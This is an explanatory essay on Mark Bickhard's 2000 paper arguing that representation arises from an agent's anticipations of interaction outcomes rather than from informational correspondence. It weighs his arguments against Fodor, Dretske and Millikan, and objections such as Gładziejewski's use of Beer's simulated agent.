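# Mark Bickhard's "Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents" (2000)

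## The paper, its question and the theories it opposes

*Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* is a short philosophical paper by Mark Bickhard on what it takes for something inside an agent to be about the world. It appeared in the June 2000 issue of *Cognitive Systems Research* (volume 1, issue 2, pages 65 to 75), and Lehigh University hosts a free author's version.

Bickhard opposes the many theories of mind that say a state in a brain or a computer represents something because it reliably occurs with that thing. On such a theory, a pattern of nerve activity that occurs when a dog is in view represents dogs. Bickhard accepts that the pattern carries information about dogs in a limited sense, but denies that this makes it a representation. He argues that representation begins when an agent anticipates how an interaction with its surroundings would turn out, because the anticipation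 can be false and the agent can find that out.

Bickhard studied mathematics, statistics and human development at the University of Chicago and practised privately as a psychotherapist until 1990. That year, according to his *Vita* (2016), he became Henry R. Luce Professor in Cognitive Robotics and the Philosophy of Knowledge at Lehigh, in Pennsylvania. The paper is accordingly aimed at philosophers of mind and people who build robots. It supports its claims by reasoning alone, without an experiment or a formal model.

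### Information, representation and content

A tree usually adds one ring to its trunk each year, so a forester who finds a stump with twelve rings can conclude that the tree lived for twelve years. (The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which adds that a very bad season may leave no ring.) The number of rings covaries with the tree's age, meaning that trees with more rings are generally older. In his case against the standard theories, Bickhard uses "information" to mean this kind of covariation between a state inside a system and something else. The covariation is a fact about the world, but it has no meaning for the tree because nothing in the tree takes the rings to be about age.

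The forester counts the rings and believes that the tree was twelve years old. This belief is a representation because it is about something for the forester. Its content is whatever specifies, for the forester, what the belief is supposed to be about. Because the belief has content, it can be true or false. If a drought year left no ring, the tree was thirteen and the belief is false. The rings themselves are not false, since there is one for each season of sufficient growth.

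Philosophers, following Paul Grice, say that the rings have "natural meaning". In the same sense, smoke in a forest means fire, and a child's spots mean measles. Natural meaning cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that Colleen has measles whether or not she does, and thoughts are like the sentence in this respect. Bickhard and most of his opponents agree that a theory of representation has to explain how this second kind of meaning arises from the first, without assuming that some of it already exists, for example in the intentions of a teacher or a programmer.

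Information is also common. The number of rings in a tree covaries with the tree's age, but equally with the number of winters it has lived through and the number of times the earth has orbited the sun since it began growing. If covariation were enough for representation, the universe would be full of representations. Bickhard therefore describes the usual approach as assuming that representation is a special kind of information and searching for the restriction that sets it apart. He argues that no restriction will work, because a theory of representation should not start from information.

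The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state counts as a representation at all from the question of why it has its particular content, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on the second. Bickhard raises both, but he mainly objects that his opponents have not explained why a state has any content at all.

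Much depends here on the words "for the system". In an earlier article, *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard defined content as the system's own knowledge of what a representation is supposed to represent, prior to any question of whether it is true. His opponents would accept part of this, since they agree that a thought cannot get its meaning, as the sign "%" does, from an observer or a convention. But Bickhard also wants the system itself to be able to discover when a representation is false, whereas the usual requirement is only that it can be false. He knew that he was adding a requirement, because the abstract of his 1998 conference paper, *Robots and Representations*, describes truth value for the system itself as "a criterion not addressed in current literature". A reader who does not accept this criterion will find some of his arguments less damaging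 than he does.

### The theories Bickhard groups together

Bickhard argues against what he calls informational correspondence. A correspondence theory is any theory on which a state represents a thing because it has some causal, lawful, structural, trained or historical relation to it. This category is very broad and includes the theories of people who spent years criticising each other.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained mental content in terms of laws. On his account, a mental symbol means *dog* because it is a law that dogs cause it. Foxes in bad light cause it too, but only because dogs do. The law about foxes depends on the law about dogs, but not vice versa. This is usually called asymmetric dependence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

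Fred Dretske, also a philosopher, began from a strict notion of information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates it, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C given R is one, assuming certain background conditions. Indication defined this way can never be mistaken. Dretske therefore appealed to the state's history and held that a state represents whatever it has acquired the *function* of indicating, for instance through learning. Such a state can misrepresent because things do not always perform their functions.

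Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by a physical machine. Bickhard attributes to it the idea that symbols represent by isomorphism: the relations among the symbols mirror the relations among the things they stand for, somewhat as they do on a map. In the connectionist networks that David Rumelhart and James McClelland made prominent in the 1980s, training adjusts the connections among many simple units until a certain pattern of activity regularly occurs with a certain kind of input. The theorist then takes the pattern to represent that kind of input.

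Ruth Millikan, whom Bickhard mentions only late in the paper, explains representation in terms of natural selection. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that led selection to favour them, and a representation's content derives from such functions. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories of this family, applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear the call for leopards, look up when they hear the call for eagles and look down when they hear the call for snakes. The consumer's behaviour fixes the content, so a leopard call is true exactly when running into a tree would be the right thing for the monkey's survival.

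Millikan's theory fits badly among the correspondence models. Bickhard says that on all such models, whether something is a representation does not depend on any action, so a perfectly passive system could have representations. This seems right about Fodor's laws and about a trained network that only classifies its inputs, but not about Millikan's theory, on which content comes from what the receiver of a signal does. Bickhard can still object that Millikan makes content depend on what happened to an agent's ancestors, but that objection is separate from the one about covariation, and he gives theories based on selected functions little more than a phrase in this paper.

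### Pragmatism and the origins of interactivism

Bickhard finds his alternative in pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that explains thought through action and that Charles Sanders Peirce and others began in the United States in the late nineteenth century. On Bickhard's account, correspondence theories have dominated since the ancient Greeks. Their proponents start from consciousness, model it on vision, and think of vision as passively receiving and processing what comes in through the eyes. Pragmatists start instead from a creature that acts. Peirce and the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget both had action-based models of representation. Bickhard agrees with their framework but thinks neither got the details right, though he leaves the reasons to other works.

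Bickhard gives only one general reason for preferring this framework. Classical approaches assumed a gulf between humans and other animals, which has not been tenable since Darwin, and pragmatism connects human and animal minds more closely. This is not much of an argument by itself, since theories like Millikan's apply to monkeys as readily as to people, and Bickhard offers it only as an illustration. His main case has to rest on the failure of correspondence theories and the success of the model he proposes instead.

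That model belongs to interactivism, Bickhard's general theory of mind, which holds that representation arises from interaction and not from encoding inputs. The theory was about thirty years old when the paper appeared. In *Inter- and En- activism* (2016), Bickhard dated its beginnings to around 1970 and described the version in his 1973 doctoral dissertation, which used the theory of abstract machines. That version connects two machines, each with a finite number of internal states, so that the outputs of each are the inputs of the other. One machine is the system and the other is its environment. Certain strings of inputs move the system from its initial state to one of its final states, and the system is said to "recognise" those strings. But here the environment generates the strings, partly in response to what the system does. So when the system reaches a final state, it has in effect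 picked out the class of environments that could have produced such a string.

In 1973 Bickhard called this sorting of environments a knowing relationship, but by 2000 he held that it yields information and no representation. In between, in his 1980 book *Cognition, Convention, and Communication*, he had proposed that a system's indications of what further interactions are possible are anticipations that can be true or false, and can therefore be representations. The 2000 paper is largely a compact defence of that idea.

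Bickhard made other changes before then. In 1983, in a book with D. M. Richie on James Gibson's theory of perception, he moved from abstract machines to dynamic systems theory, because abstract machines cannot capture timing. In the 1993 article he set out the problem of content at much greater length (49 pages) and began to ground the difference between going right and going wrong in the physics of systems that cease to exist unless they are kept going. In 1995 he and the computer scientist Loren Terveen published *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, which applies the criticism to particular authors and projects, including the AI systems CYC and SOAR. A short 1996 conference paper, *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, already presented representation as the obvious solution to the problem of what an agent should do next, known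 as action selection.

The 2000 paper relies heavily on these works. Bickhard says that a full survey of the problems with correspondence would take a book, so he gives a few examples and repeatedly refers the reader to the 1995 volume for the rest. He supports several of his broadest claims with a citation rather than an argument, including the claim that no existing account explains which of a state's many correspondences is the representational one.

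In later literature, "Bickhard 2000" often refers to a different article. Bickhard's *Vita* lists seven items for that year. One of them, "Autonomy, Function, and Representation", appeared in a special issue of *Communication and Cognition – Artificial Intelligence* on artificial life and autonomous systems (volume 17, issue 3–4, pages 111 to 131). Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, credits "Bickhard (2000)" with an analysis of what autonomy implies for function and representation and, according to his reference list, means this article. Bickhard himself, in the 2016 retrospective, uses "Bickhard 2000" for a third text, a chapter on motivation and emotion.

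The confusion matters because "autonomous" has two meanings here. For Barandiaran, who draws on "Autonomy, Function, and Representation", an autonomous system is above all one that maintains itself, as a living thing does. In the *Cognitive Systems Research* paper, autonomous agents are animals or robots that interact with the world and have to select their actions. Bickhard offers no theory of self-maintenance there, so a claim about self-maintenance that cites "Bickhard 2000" is almost certainly based on the other article.

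### The plan of the argument

Bickhard first argues that information is the wrong category for understanding representation. He outlines the interactive model, in which an agent's anticipations can be true or false and the agent can check them. He then returns to information and explains that it is useful because an agent whose anticipations had no connection with its surroundings would do badly. In a further section on autonomous agents, he claims that robot builders encounter interactive representation whether they realise it or not.

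Bickhard uses "information" in two senses. When he calls information a blind alley for understanding representation, he means covariation, which, as the standard theories use it, links a state to something outside the system and usually in the past. But he also describes the anticipations as information, of a "quite non-standard" form, because they inform the system about what it could do next. These concern the future and the system's own internal outcomes.

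Bickhard is more confident in his criticism than in his own proposal. He calls the interactive model "a strong candidate" for capturing the basic nature of representation, but he calls correspondence theories "fundamentally incoherent". The second claim is harder to establish. He needs an argument that covers every correspondence relation, including those nobody has yet proposed, so pointing out gaps in Fodor's or Dretske's theory would not be enough.

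## Why covarying with the world is not yet representing it

Bickhard offers four arguments against correspondence theories. Two are about error, one is about the origin of content, and one is about how many things any state covaries with.

### Whether a correspondence can be false

Suppose that a state in someone's brain represents a desk because it stands in a certain relation to a desk. Bickhard argues that the state could then never be false, whatever the relation is:

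1. Either the relation holds or it does not.
2. If it holds, the desk exists and the representation is true.
3. If it does not hold, there is no representation, and so nothing that could be false.
4. Therefore there are no false representations.

People obviously do have false representations, so the theory must be wrong.

The argument works against Dretske's strict notion of information. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, that notion makes it puzzling how a state could misrepresent. But the argument's third premise is true only if the relation has to hold on the occasion when the state occurs. Fodor avoids this requirement by appealing to laws, which hold whether or not a desk is present at the time, and Dretske and Millikan avoid it by appealing to the past.

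Fodor still has to explain why a symbol that foxes sometimes cause means *dog* and not *dog or fox*. If it meant *dog or fox*, a fox could never cause an error. He answers with asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do, so it means *dog* and is false when a fox causes it.

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, replies with a counterexample. Nerve cells have receptors where molecules called neurotransmitters dock. Some poisons mimic a neurotransmitter and dock in the same receptor. The poison could not dock if the neurotransmitter could not, but the neurotransmitter could still dock if the poison could not. The two molecules therefore satisfy Fodor's condition, yet the cell does not falsely represent the poison as a neurotransmitter, and at most something in the cell has malfunctioned.

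The example shows that asymmetric dependence is not enough to make a state a representation. Fodor may still be right about what distinguishes true representations from false ones, once some states do represent, and in 1993 Bickhard wrote that "something about this intuition must be correct". So Fodor has an answer to the argument about error, though perhaps not to the question of why anything in the head represents at all. Bickhard does not discuss this in the 2000 paper. He says there that "there is no acceptable proposal on the table" and cites two books, one by Fodor and one about him.

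The argument is also weak against theories based on isomorphism, since a map can be inaccurate. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who defends such a theory, describes a toy car that steers by following a groove in a card. If the groove has the same structure as the path through a maze, the car gets through. The same card would be wrong for a different maze. In 2009 Bickhard accepted that this looks promising as an account of error, but objected that the card has no structure of its own. If the car followed changes in magnetisation along the groove instead of its bends, the same card would have a different structure.

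### Functions that can fail

Dretske and Millikan explain error as a failure to perform a function that learning or selection has given something. Frogs, for example, have nerve cells that respond to small dark moving things and trigger a snap of the tongue. On this view, the cells' activity represents flies because selection favoured it for helping frogs catch them. Activity triggered by a pellet fails to perform this function, so it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

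This answers the argument about error, because the facts that fix the content are in the past and do not change when a pellet appears. Bickhard conceded this in 2009, writing that there is "no conceptual difficulty" in how Millikan allows for a mismatch between content and world. In the 2000 paper, however, he simply counted such theories among those his criticisms cover.

His main objection, which he develops in other work, is that an animal's history makes no difference to what it can do now. If a lion suddenly came into existence, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo, its heart would pump blood and its eyes would work. But it would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory none of its organs would have a function. Millikan accepts this result. Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, conclude that functions of this sort have no causal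 consequences, since a lion without them behaves exactly like a lion with them. Bickhard applies the same reasoning to content. If the content of a state consists in facts about the past, it cannot affect what the animal does, and the animal cannot use it to detect an error.

Christensen and Bickhard add that the theory is circular, because a new trait has to be useful before selection can favour it, and usefulness is a normative notion. (They prefer to define function by what a part now contributes to keeping the organism going.) The circularity charge is weaker, because selection requires only that animals with the trait leave more offspring, which a defender of Millikan can describe without normative terms. They make a better point when they object that, on the historical theory, mild shortsightedness is just as dysfunctional as total heart failure, because the theory takes no account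 of how a failure affects the animal.

How much the causal objection matters depends on what content is supposed to explain. Many ordinary properties are historical. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. A defender of Millikan can say that content is historical in the same way, and that history explains why frogs have fly-catching cells. Christensen and Bickhard agree that history explains why the cells exist, and object only to the claim that having a function *consists in* having a history. But if content is historical, a frog's representing a fly doesn't explain why it snaps, since a duplicate with no history would snap too. Anyone who thinks that beliefs cause actions will find this hard to accept.

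Bickhard seems to go too far in applying the objection to learning. Dretske holds that an internal state comes to control a behaviour *because* of what it indicates about the conditions for success. Bickhard answers that this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation between the state and those conditions. But a correlation can shape a rat's brain even if the rat has no access to it. If pressing a lever brings food only when a light is on, food follows only the presses the rat makes in the light, and the rat learns to repeat those.

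Philosophers still disagree about the role of history. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines whether theories like Millikan's commit the alleged fallacy of using evolution to explain what goes on in an individual. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) attacks theories that keep functions but drop the history. Hundertmark argues that these theories require parts of the animal to have certain dispositions, such as a tendency to change a representation that does not match the world. But a thing can have a disposition without showing it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film does not dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. If the theorist considers only the animal's actual body and surroundings, an animal in bad enough circumstances has no representational contents. If the theorist appeals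 to standard conditions, something has to settle which conditions are standard, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidate is past design or selection. Hundertmark's main targets are Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay, but Bickhard also wants functions without history, so he needs an answer too.

### Checking a desk against itself

The second argument concerns system-detectable error. Someone who wants to check whether there is a desk in front of her has to compare her representation of the desk with what is there. But according to Bickhard, her only access to what is there is through that same representation, so she would be checking the representation against itself and couldn't detect an error.

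Sceptics have long concluded from this argument that nobody knows anything. Bickhard rejects that conclusion because people and animals correct their actions and learn from their mistakes, which they could not do if they never detected an error. He infers that the conception of representation that leads to the circle is at fault. On his account, an agent escapes the circle because it can check an anticipation against an internal outcome.

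The obvious reply is that she can touch the desk. Bickhard answered this kind of reply in 1993, arguing that she has access to the consequences of her belief only through further representations, which are equally open to doubt. The circle then includes all her representations, not just one.

This larger circle prevents her from proving that there is a desk, but it does not obviously prevent her from discovering an error. If she seems to see a desk and her hand passes through it, at least one of her representations is false, even if she cannot yet tell which. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, describe control systems that monitor the accuracy of an internal model in this way, by checking its consistency with several sources of feedback. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* combines such checks with a theory of content based on biological function.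 So a correspondence theorist seems able to allow for system-detectable error by adding a mechanism that compares representations with each other.

Bickhard could respond that two states conflict only if they already have content. A circuit might react whenever a certain visual pattern occurs without a certain tactile one, but the reaction registers a falsehood only if at least one of the patterns is about a desk. This response is reasonable, but it replaces the objection that checking is circular with the objection that correspondences do not supply content.

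In 2009 Bickhard gave another reason why error detection is impossible on his opponents' theories. He argued that an organism needs access to its content to compare it with the world, and that it has no access to its evolutionary history or to Fodor's laws. This requirement is too strong, because a child can discover that the liquid in a glass is not water without knowing what makes her thought a thought about water.

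### Whether the demand is fair

It is fair to require that a theory of representation allow for error detection, because many creatures learn from their errors, and Bickhard asks in 2009 only that an agent be able to detect errors "however fallibly and occasionally". Correspondence theories may well meet this requirement if consistency checks work. A much stronger requirement is that a system has a representation only if it could detect that the representation is false. The argument from learning does not support this, since a creature can learn from some of its errors without being able to detect all of them.

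In a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, Fodor compares himself with Macbeth, who sometimes startles at a dagger that is not there. Both of them can recover from such mistakes, whereas a frog cannot tell flies from pellets. Fodor did not make much of this ability to detect one's own errors, but Bickhard made it a requirement for representation. On the strong version of the requirement, a frog that cannot tell the difference does not represent flies at all. That may be right about frogs, though it is harder to accept for a person with a fixed delusion, who may be unable to discover that it is false. Bickhard can say that he requires errors to be detectable only in principle, but then he has to explain why the frog's mistake is not detectable in principle too.

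*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, in *Mind & Language*, argues that requiring error detection is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that researchers posit to explain visual illusions. In one familiar illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The viewer has detected the error, but her visual system seems not to have. The objection is strongest if the part of the brain that represents the lines must also detect the error. Bickhard usually speaks of the whole agent, so he may be able to answer the objection.

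*The Significance of Misrepresentation for Theories of Mental Representation* (2016), a doctoral thesis, also defends the requirement that a system must be able to detect errors in its own representations in order to represent at all, and explains such detection by coherence. Bickhard wrote in 2009 that nobody in the literature had tried to account for system-detectable error, but others have since worked on the problem. A theorist may still ask whether the requirement applies. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, raise this kind of question about a related objection from the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, pointing out that it succeeds only if theories of selected function have to meet two separate criteria.

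### Where content comes from

Representations exist now but did not exist at the Big Bang, so they must have emerged from things that were not representations. Any theory that makes this emergence impossible is therefore false. Few people in this debate would reject any of these steps, but they disagree about whether correspondence theories do make it impossible.

Bickhard defended this premise in 1993 with the example of Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S only because the people who use the code already know about dots, letters and the rule that connects them. The dots borrow their content from the letter. One code can borrow from another, but the chain must end with symbols that have nothing to borrow from. One can say only that such a symbol represents whatever it represents, which gives it no content. In his view, natural correspondences do not solve this problem. His example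 in *The interactivist model* is a count of neutrinos in a mine, from which physicists can learn about fusion in the sun because they already know how the two are connected.

The argument is strongest against Fodor's claim that basic concepts are innate. Fodor noted that theories of learning explain how a learner confirms or rejects hypotheses, and that a learner needs concepts to frame them. He concluded that learning can combine basic concepts but cannot supply them, so they must be present from birth. Bickhard (1998), in *Whither Representation?*, replies by asking how evolution could have produced them. It could not have done so if new content cannot emerge at all, and if new content can emerge in evolution, Fodor needs a further argument to show that it cannot emerge in a developing brain.

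If Fodor replied that evolution does not need concepts to start with because it does not test hypotheses, he would concede that some process other than hypothesis testing can produce a concept, and such a process might also occur in a child. Bickhard quotes a remark from a 1980 volume in which Fodor said he was inclined to think that his own argument "has to be wrong" and that there must be a notion of learning quite unlike the existing ones.

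The argument is much weaker against Dretske and Millikan. They set out to explain how representation arises from causes, learning and selection, none of which presupposes it. If Millikan is right, the first representation appeared long after the Big Bang, when selection had favoured some state for the right sort of effect. Bickhard would reply that a correspondence emerged, not a representation. He said the same of connectionist networks in 1993, arguing that training produces a correspondence with certain inputs, but the network does not learn that there is a correspondence or what it is with. So he can call emergence impossible on these theories only by assuming that correspondence with a suitable history does not amount to content, which is what he set out to prove.

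### One state, many correspondences

When someone looks at a desk, she is in a state that corresponds to the desk. Bickhard points out that this state also corresponds to activity in her retina, the light that reached it, quantum processes in the desk's surface and the desk as it was last week. If the desk is made of plastic, the state also corresponds to the pumping of the oil, the growth of the plants that became the oil and the fusion in the sun that fed the plants. He asks which of these correspondences is the representational one. He says that none of the existing answers work, but he doesn't examine any of them.

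The list mixes two kinds of relation. The oil is part of the causal history of this particular desk, but the same state occurs when someone sees a wooden desk, so it does not covary with oil. A theorist who relies on covariation can therefore exclude the oil, the plants and the sun. The light and the retina are harder to exclude, because they come between the desk and the brain whenever anyone sees a desk. Asymmetric dependence might even seem to imply that the state represents the retinal pattern, since desks would not cause the state if retinal patterns did not. Fodor's defenders can answer that no single retinal pattern is necessary, because a desk produces a different one from every angle.

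Selected functions offer a more direct answer. Frogs survived because they ate flies, not patterns of light, so the correspondence with flies explains why selection favoured the frog's nerve cells. In 1993, Bickhard allowed that this proposal might identify the correspondence that matters to the frog's survival, but said that it does so only from an observer's perspective. The frog itself doesn't know about the correspondence or what its nerve cells correspond to.

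The word "observer" is misleading here, since flies fed the ancestors of frogs whether or not anyone was watching. The remaining objection is that the frog does not know what its state corresponds to. If representation requires this knowledge, no correspondence could be enough, because knowing what a state corresponds to already involves representing that thing. Bickhard agrees, and concludes that content must come from something other than correspondence. His opponents can equally conclude that a state may be about flies for a frog even if the frog knows nothing about how the state came to be about them.

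## How an anticipation can be true or false for the agent

Bickhard looks for the source of content in action selection, because something inside an animal or a robot has to determine what it does next.

### From triggering to anticipation

The simplest solution is a trigger, which makes the system do X whenever a certain input arrives while the system is in a certain state. A bacterium works roughly this way when it keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and tumbles when the sugar is getting less concentrated. Triggering is good enough if the world is so reliable that the triggered action is always right, or if a wrong action does almost no harm. It works less well for an animal that keeps meeting new combinations of inputs and internal conditions.

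In *Interaction and Representation* (1999), Bickhard describes a frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk. The frog could flick its tongue or jump into the water. To choose, it needs something inside it that marks both actions as available without starting either. It should choose by results, so something must also mark where each action would lead.

An anticipation (the 2000 paper's word is "indication") therefore indicates that an interaction X is possible now and that X would leave the agent in internal outcome Q. If Q is in some sense desirable, X might be a good thing to do. If the agent does X and ends up in some other state, it can register the failure, which can change what it does next. Bickhard takes this to be the most basic form of representation. The anticipation attributes a property to the present environment, that X would lead to Q in it, and this attribution may be false.

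### Avoiding a circle

In two places, this account might assume representation instead of explaining it. If the outcome the frog anticipates is a fly in its mouth, the frog would have to represent the fly to find out whether the anticipation came true. So the outcome has to be a state of the frog itself, which can affect what happens next in the frog without representing anything.

The 1999 article explains how this could work using pointers, in the programmer's sense of an address that leads a program to another piece of code. One pointer leads to the subroutine that would carry out the interaction, and another to the internal state in which the interaction might end. A machine can follow a pointer without representing what it leads to, which seems to answer the worry that "indicate" is already a word for representing. Pointers do not explain why failing to reach Q is an *error* and not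 just something that happens. Bickhard relies on his theory of self-maintenance to explain that.

The other danger is the word "desirable". If an animal does X because it wants Q, and wanting Q involves representing it, the account is circular again. Bickhard replies that a goal can be a bare switch. A mechanism can switch one way when blood sugar is below a threshold and the other way when it is above. The blood sugar itself works the switch, so nothing has to represent the threshold. (He adds that action selection need not involve explicit goals at all.)

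An animal with such a switch may also anticipate that a certain interaction would end with the switch in its other position, and this anticipation can be false. The switch itself is not an anticipation, and neither its position nor low blood sugar can be false.

### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, a small wheeled robot has a light sensor, a bumper switch that closes on contact, and a counter that goes up by one for every centimetre its wheels roll. Whenever the light reading is below 20, the robot sets up an anticipation that driving forward until the bumper closes would leave the counter at 40. The reading is now 18. The robot drives forward, and the bumper closes when the counter is at 12.

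The robot needs no outside observer to detect a failed anticipation or respond to it. It subtracts 12 from 40 and gets 28, which is more than the 3 counts it tolerates, so a switch flips and the robot backs up and tries another direction. After several such failures, it might stop setting up this anticipation when the reading is below 20, or replace the 40 with 12.

The anticipation that driving forward there and then would end at 40 was false. The count of 12 was still correct, because the wheels did roll that far before contact.

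The robot represents no wall, box or distance, although someone watching might say that it was wrong about the distance to the wall or did not know about the box on the floor. Its anticipation would have come true in any environment where driving forward ends at 40, which requires a stretch of free floor, enough grip for the tyres, and something solid enough to close the bumper. On Bickhard's account, these properties are the content of the anticipation, and the content is implicit because nothing in the robot specifies them. If the floor were slippery, the wheels might roll 40 centimetres while the robot advanced only 30, and an obstacle 30 centimetres away would make the anticipation true. So its content is not "there is an obstacle 40 centimetres ahead". For the same reason, a failure shows that some condition did not hold, but not which one.

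Bickhard accepts the parallel result for frogs. In his view, a frog represents an opportunity for "tongue-flicking-and-eating", not flies. This is awkward when a frog snaps at a pellet, because its anticipation is false only if eating the pellet leaves it in a different internal state than eating a fly would. If the two states are the same, the anticipation was true, and on this theory the frog made no mistake.

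The robot may also have anticipated that turning left and driving would end at 25. It never turned left, so it never tested this, but the drive either would or would not have ended at 25, depending on the floor there. In the 2000 paper, Bickhard makes truth depend on whether the environment supports the anticipation, so an anticipation is true or false even if the agent never acts on it. The wording is less careful at one point in the 1999 article, which equates error with the system's failure to enter the anticipated state. Taken literally, that would leave untested anticipations with no truth value, and an agent that chooses among several options leaves most of them untested. The later wording is better, though it makes truth depend on what would have happened, and Bickhard offers no account of such facts.

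### What the sensor reading does

The light reading of 18 carries information in the sense of covariation, because readings below 20 may occur mostly in the shade of a wall. This information connects the robot's anticipations to its surroundings, but Bickhard denies that the reading represents the shade or the wall.

The reading does what Bickhard calls differentiation. It sorts environments into those that produce 18 and those that produce something else, without representing what the members of either group have in common. A drive also differentiates environments, since some end it at 12 and others at 40. A sensor is the simple case, in which the system receives inputs without doing anything to produce them.

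A differentiation cannot be false, because the robot is in a situation that produces a reading of 18, whether the cause is a wall or dirt on the lens. An engineer could call the reading from a dirty lens wrong only by comparing it with a brightness the robot has no other access to. Error becomes possible when the robot uses the reading to set up the anticipation of 40. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* (2004), Bickhard says that differentiation provides "contact" with the environment and anticipation provides "content". He can therefore accept neuroscientists' findings about how cells in the eye or ear respond, and dispute only that those responses are representations.

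The anticipation is information only in Bickhard's non-standard sense. It concerns the future, whereas the light reading results from light that has already arrived. It also relates two of the robot's own processes, driving and counting, whereas the reading relates the robot to something outside it. Whether the anticipation is true depends on the environment, not on whether that internal relation exists. The link between driving and a count of 40 was in the robot all along, and the room made it false. Bickhard's argument that a correspondence can never be false therefore doesn't apply to an anticipation, because an anticipation still exists when it turns out to be wrong.

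### How anticipations could add up to an object

Children seem to represent toy blocks, not merely the outcomes of handling them. Bickhard explains this by proposing that anticipations can form webs, in which the outcome of one interaction can set up anticipations of others, and these can set up more. If a system always anticipates Y after obtaining the outcome of X, it in effect treats all X environments as Y environments. That connection is explicit and can also be false, although what makes something an X environment remains implicit.

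A toy block offers a child many interactions, such as looking at it, turning it, dropping it and chewing it. Some need preparation, since she has to turn the block before she can see the pattern on the far side. But she can get from any of them to any other, and none of them rules out the rest. This web of interactions also survives when she puts the block in a toy box or leaves it in another room, though not when someone burns or crushes it. Bickhard proposes that representing the block means having a web with these properties, an idea he takes largely from Piaget. He treats numbers similarly. One system interacts with the world, and a second system that interacts with the first in the same way could represent the fact that the first did something three times.

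This is only a sketch, and it does not explain how a child can think about one particular block rather than another just like it, since identical blocks support identical webs. Bickhard grants in the 1999 article that an interactive representation does not uniquely specify what it represents, and he counts this as a strength. It may be a strength for an agent that only needs to know what it can do, but this is less clear for a child who wants her own block back.

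### Whether guiding action is enough

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, agrees that representations guide action, but denies that guiding action makes something a representation. He uses the philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge", which requires anyone who calls part of a system a representation to show that it does the job of one and that calling it one helps explain something. A gun's firing pin fails this test. It is useful because it moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, but it does not represent the pulling of the trigger.

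Gładziejewski applies this to interactivism. Every action succeeds under some conditions and fails under others. If the content of an anticipation is just the conditions under which the action would succeed, one can describe the agent completely by listing its possible actions and those conditions. Adding that the agent also *represents* the conditions explains nothing further. Calling the content implicit does not help, because that assumes there is some content to begin with. Appealing to error detection does not help either, because a failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation was guiding it.

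This argument is weaker against the 2000 paper than it looks, because in that paper an action can succeed even when the anticipation is false. Suppose the robot's battery is low and the obstacle it hits at 12 is its charging station. The drive succeeded by any ordinary standard, but the anticipation of 40 was false, and the mismatch explains why the robot changes its setting afterwards. A list of actions with their conditions of success would leave out this mismatch. Gładziejewski could still say that "the counts did not match" explains the change just as well as "the anticipation was false". That is a fair point, but a similar one applies to almost any theory that explains representation in terms of something else.

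### Randall Beer's simulated agent

Gładziejewski also offers a counterexample. In 2003 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer published a mathematical analysis of a simulated agent. Clark calls it "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling" in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's article. Beer wanted to show that this kind of analysis can explain behaviour that at first seems to need a more traditional explanation.

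The agent lives in a two-dimensional world and can move only left and right. Objects fall towards it from above, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Some objects are hybrids of the two shapes. A simulated eye feeds a neural network with three layers, the last of which moves the agent. Beer evolved the agent by simulated natural selection. When he analysed the network, he found no model of the environment, and no internal state that occurred systematically and exclusively with circles or with diamonds. The agent seemed to make and unmake its "decision" repeatedly as an object fell. Beer concluded that the agent had no representations.

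But the agent does select between two actions, and either can go wrong, for example when the agent catches a diamond. Activity in the middle layer precedes each action and can cause it. According to Gładziejewski, that activity meets Bickhard's conditions for indicating a possible interaction, so Bickhard would have to say that it represents. Gładziejewski concludes that the theory classifies too many things as representations.

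Whether the activity meets the conditions depends on what an anticipation must include. Gładziejewski describes an indication, roughly, as an internal state that certain circumstances produce and that enables the system to perform an action. He notes in a footnote that Bickhard "sometimes" also requires the system to indicate the action's internal outcome, but he does not apply this requirement to Beer's agent. In the 2000 paper the outcome is essential, because without Q the agent has nothing to check. Nothing in Gładziejewski's description suggests that the agent anticipates the state that catching would leave it in, or that it can tell, as Beer can, that catching a diamond was a mistake. By the standard of the 2000 paper, the agent looks more like an elaborate trigger than a system that represents.

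This defence is good but incomplete, because the network might contain something that works as an anticipated outcome. To find out, someone would have to identify activity that depends on how the agent's own movement is about to change its input, and then show that the agent behaves differently when that change does not follow. Bickhard also weakens the defence in the 2004 chapter, where he writes that even a triggered action presupposes that the circumstances suit it, and identifies content with such presuppositions about the environment. An agent that catches a diamond presupposes something false in this sense. Bickhard still calls only indications representations, but he no longer has a clear reason to exclude triggers. Gładziejewski, who draws on this chapter and not on the 2000 paper, has a stronger case against it.

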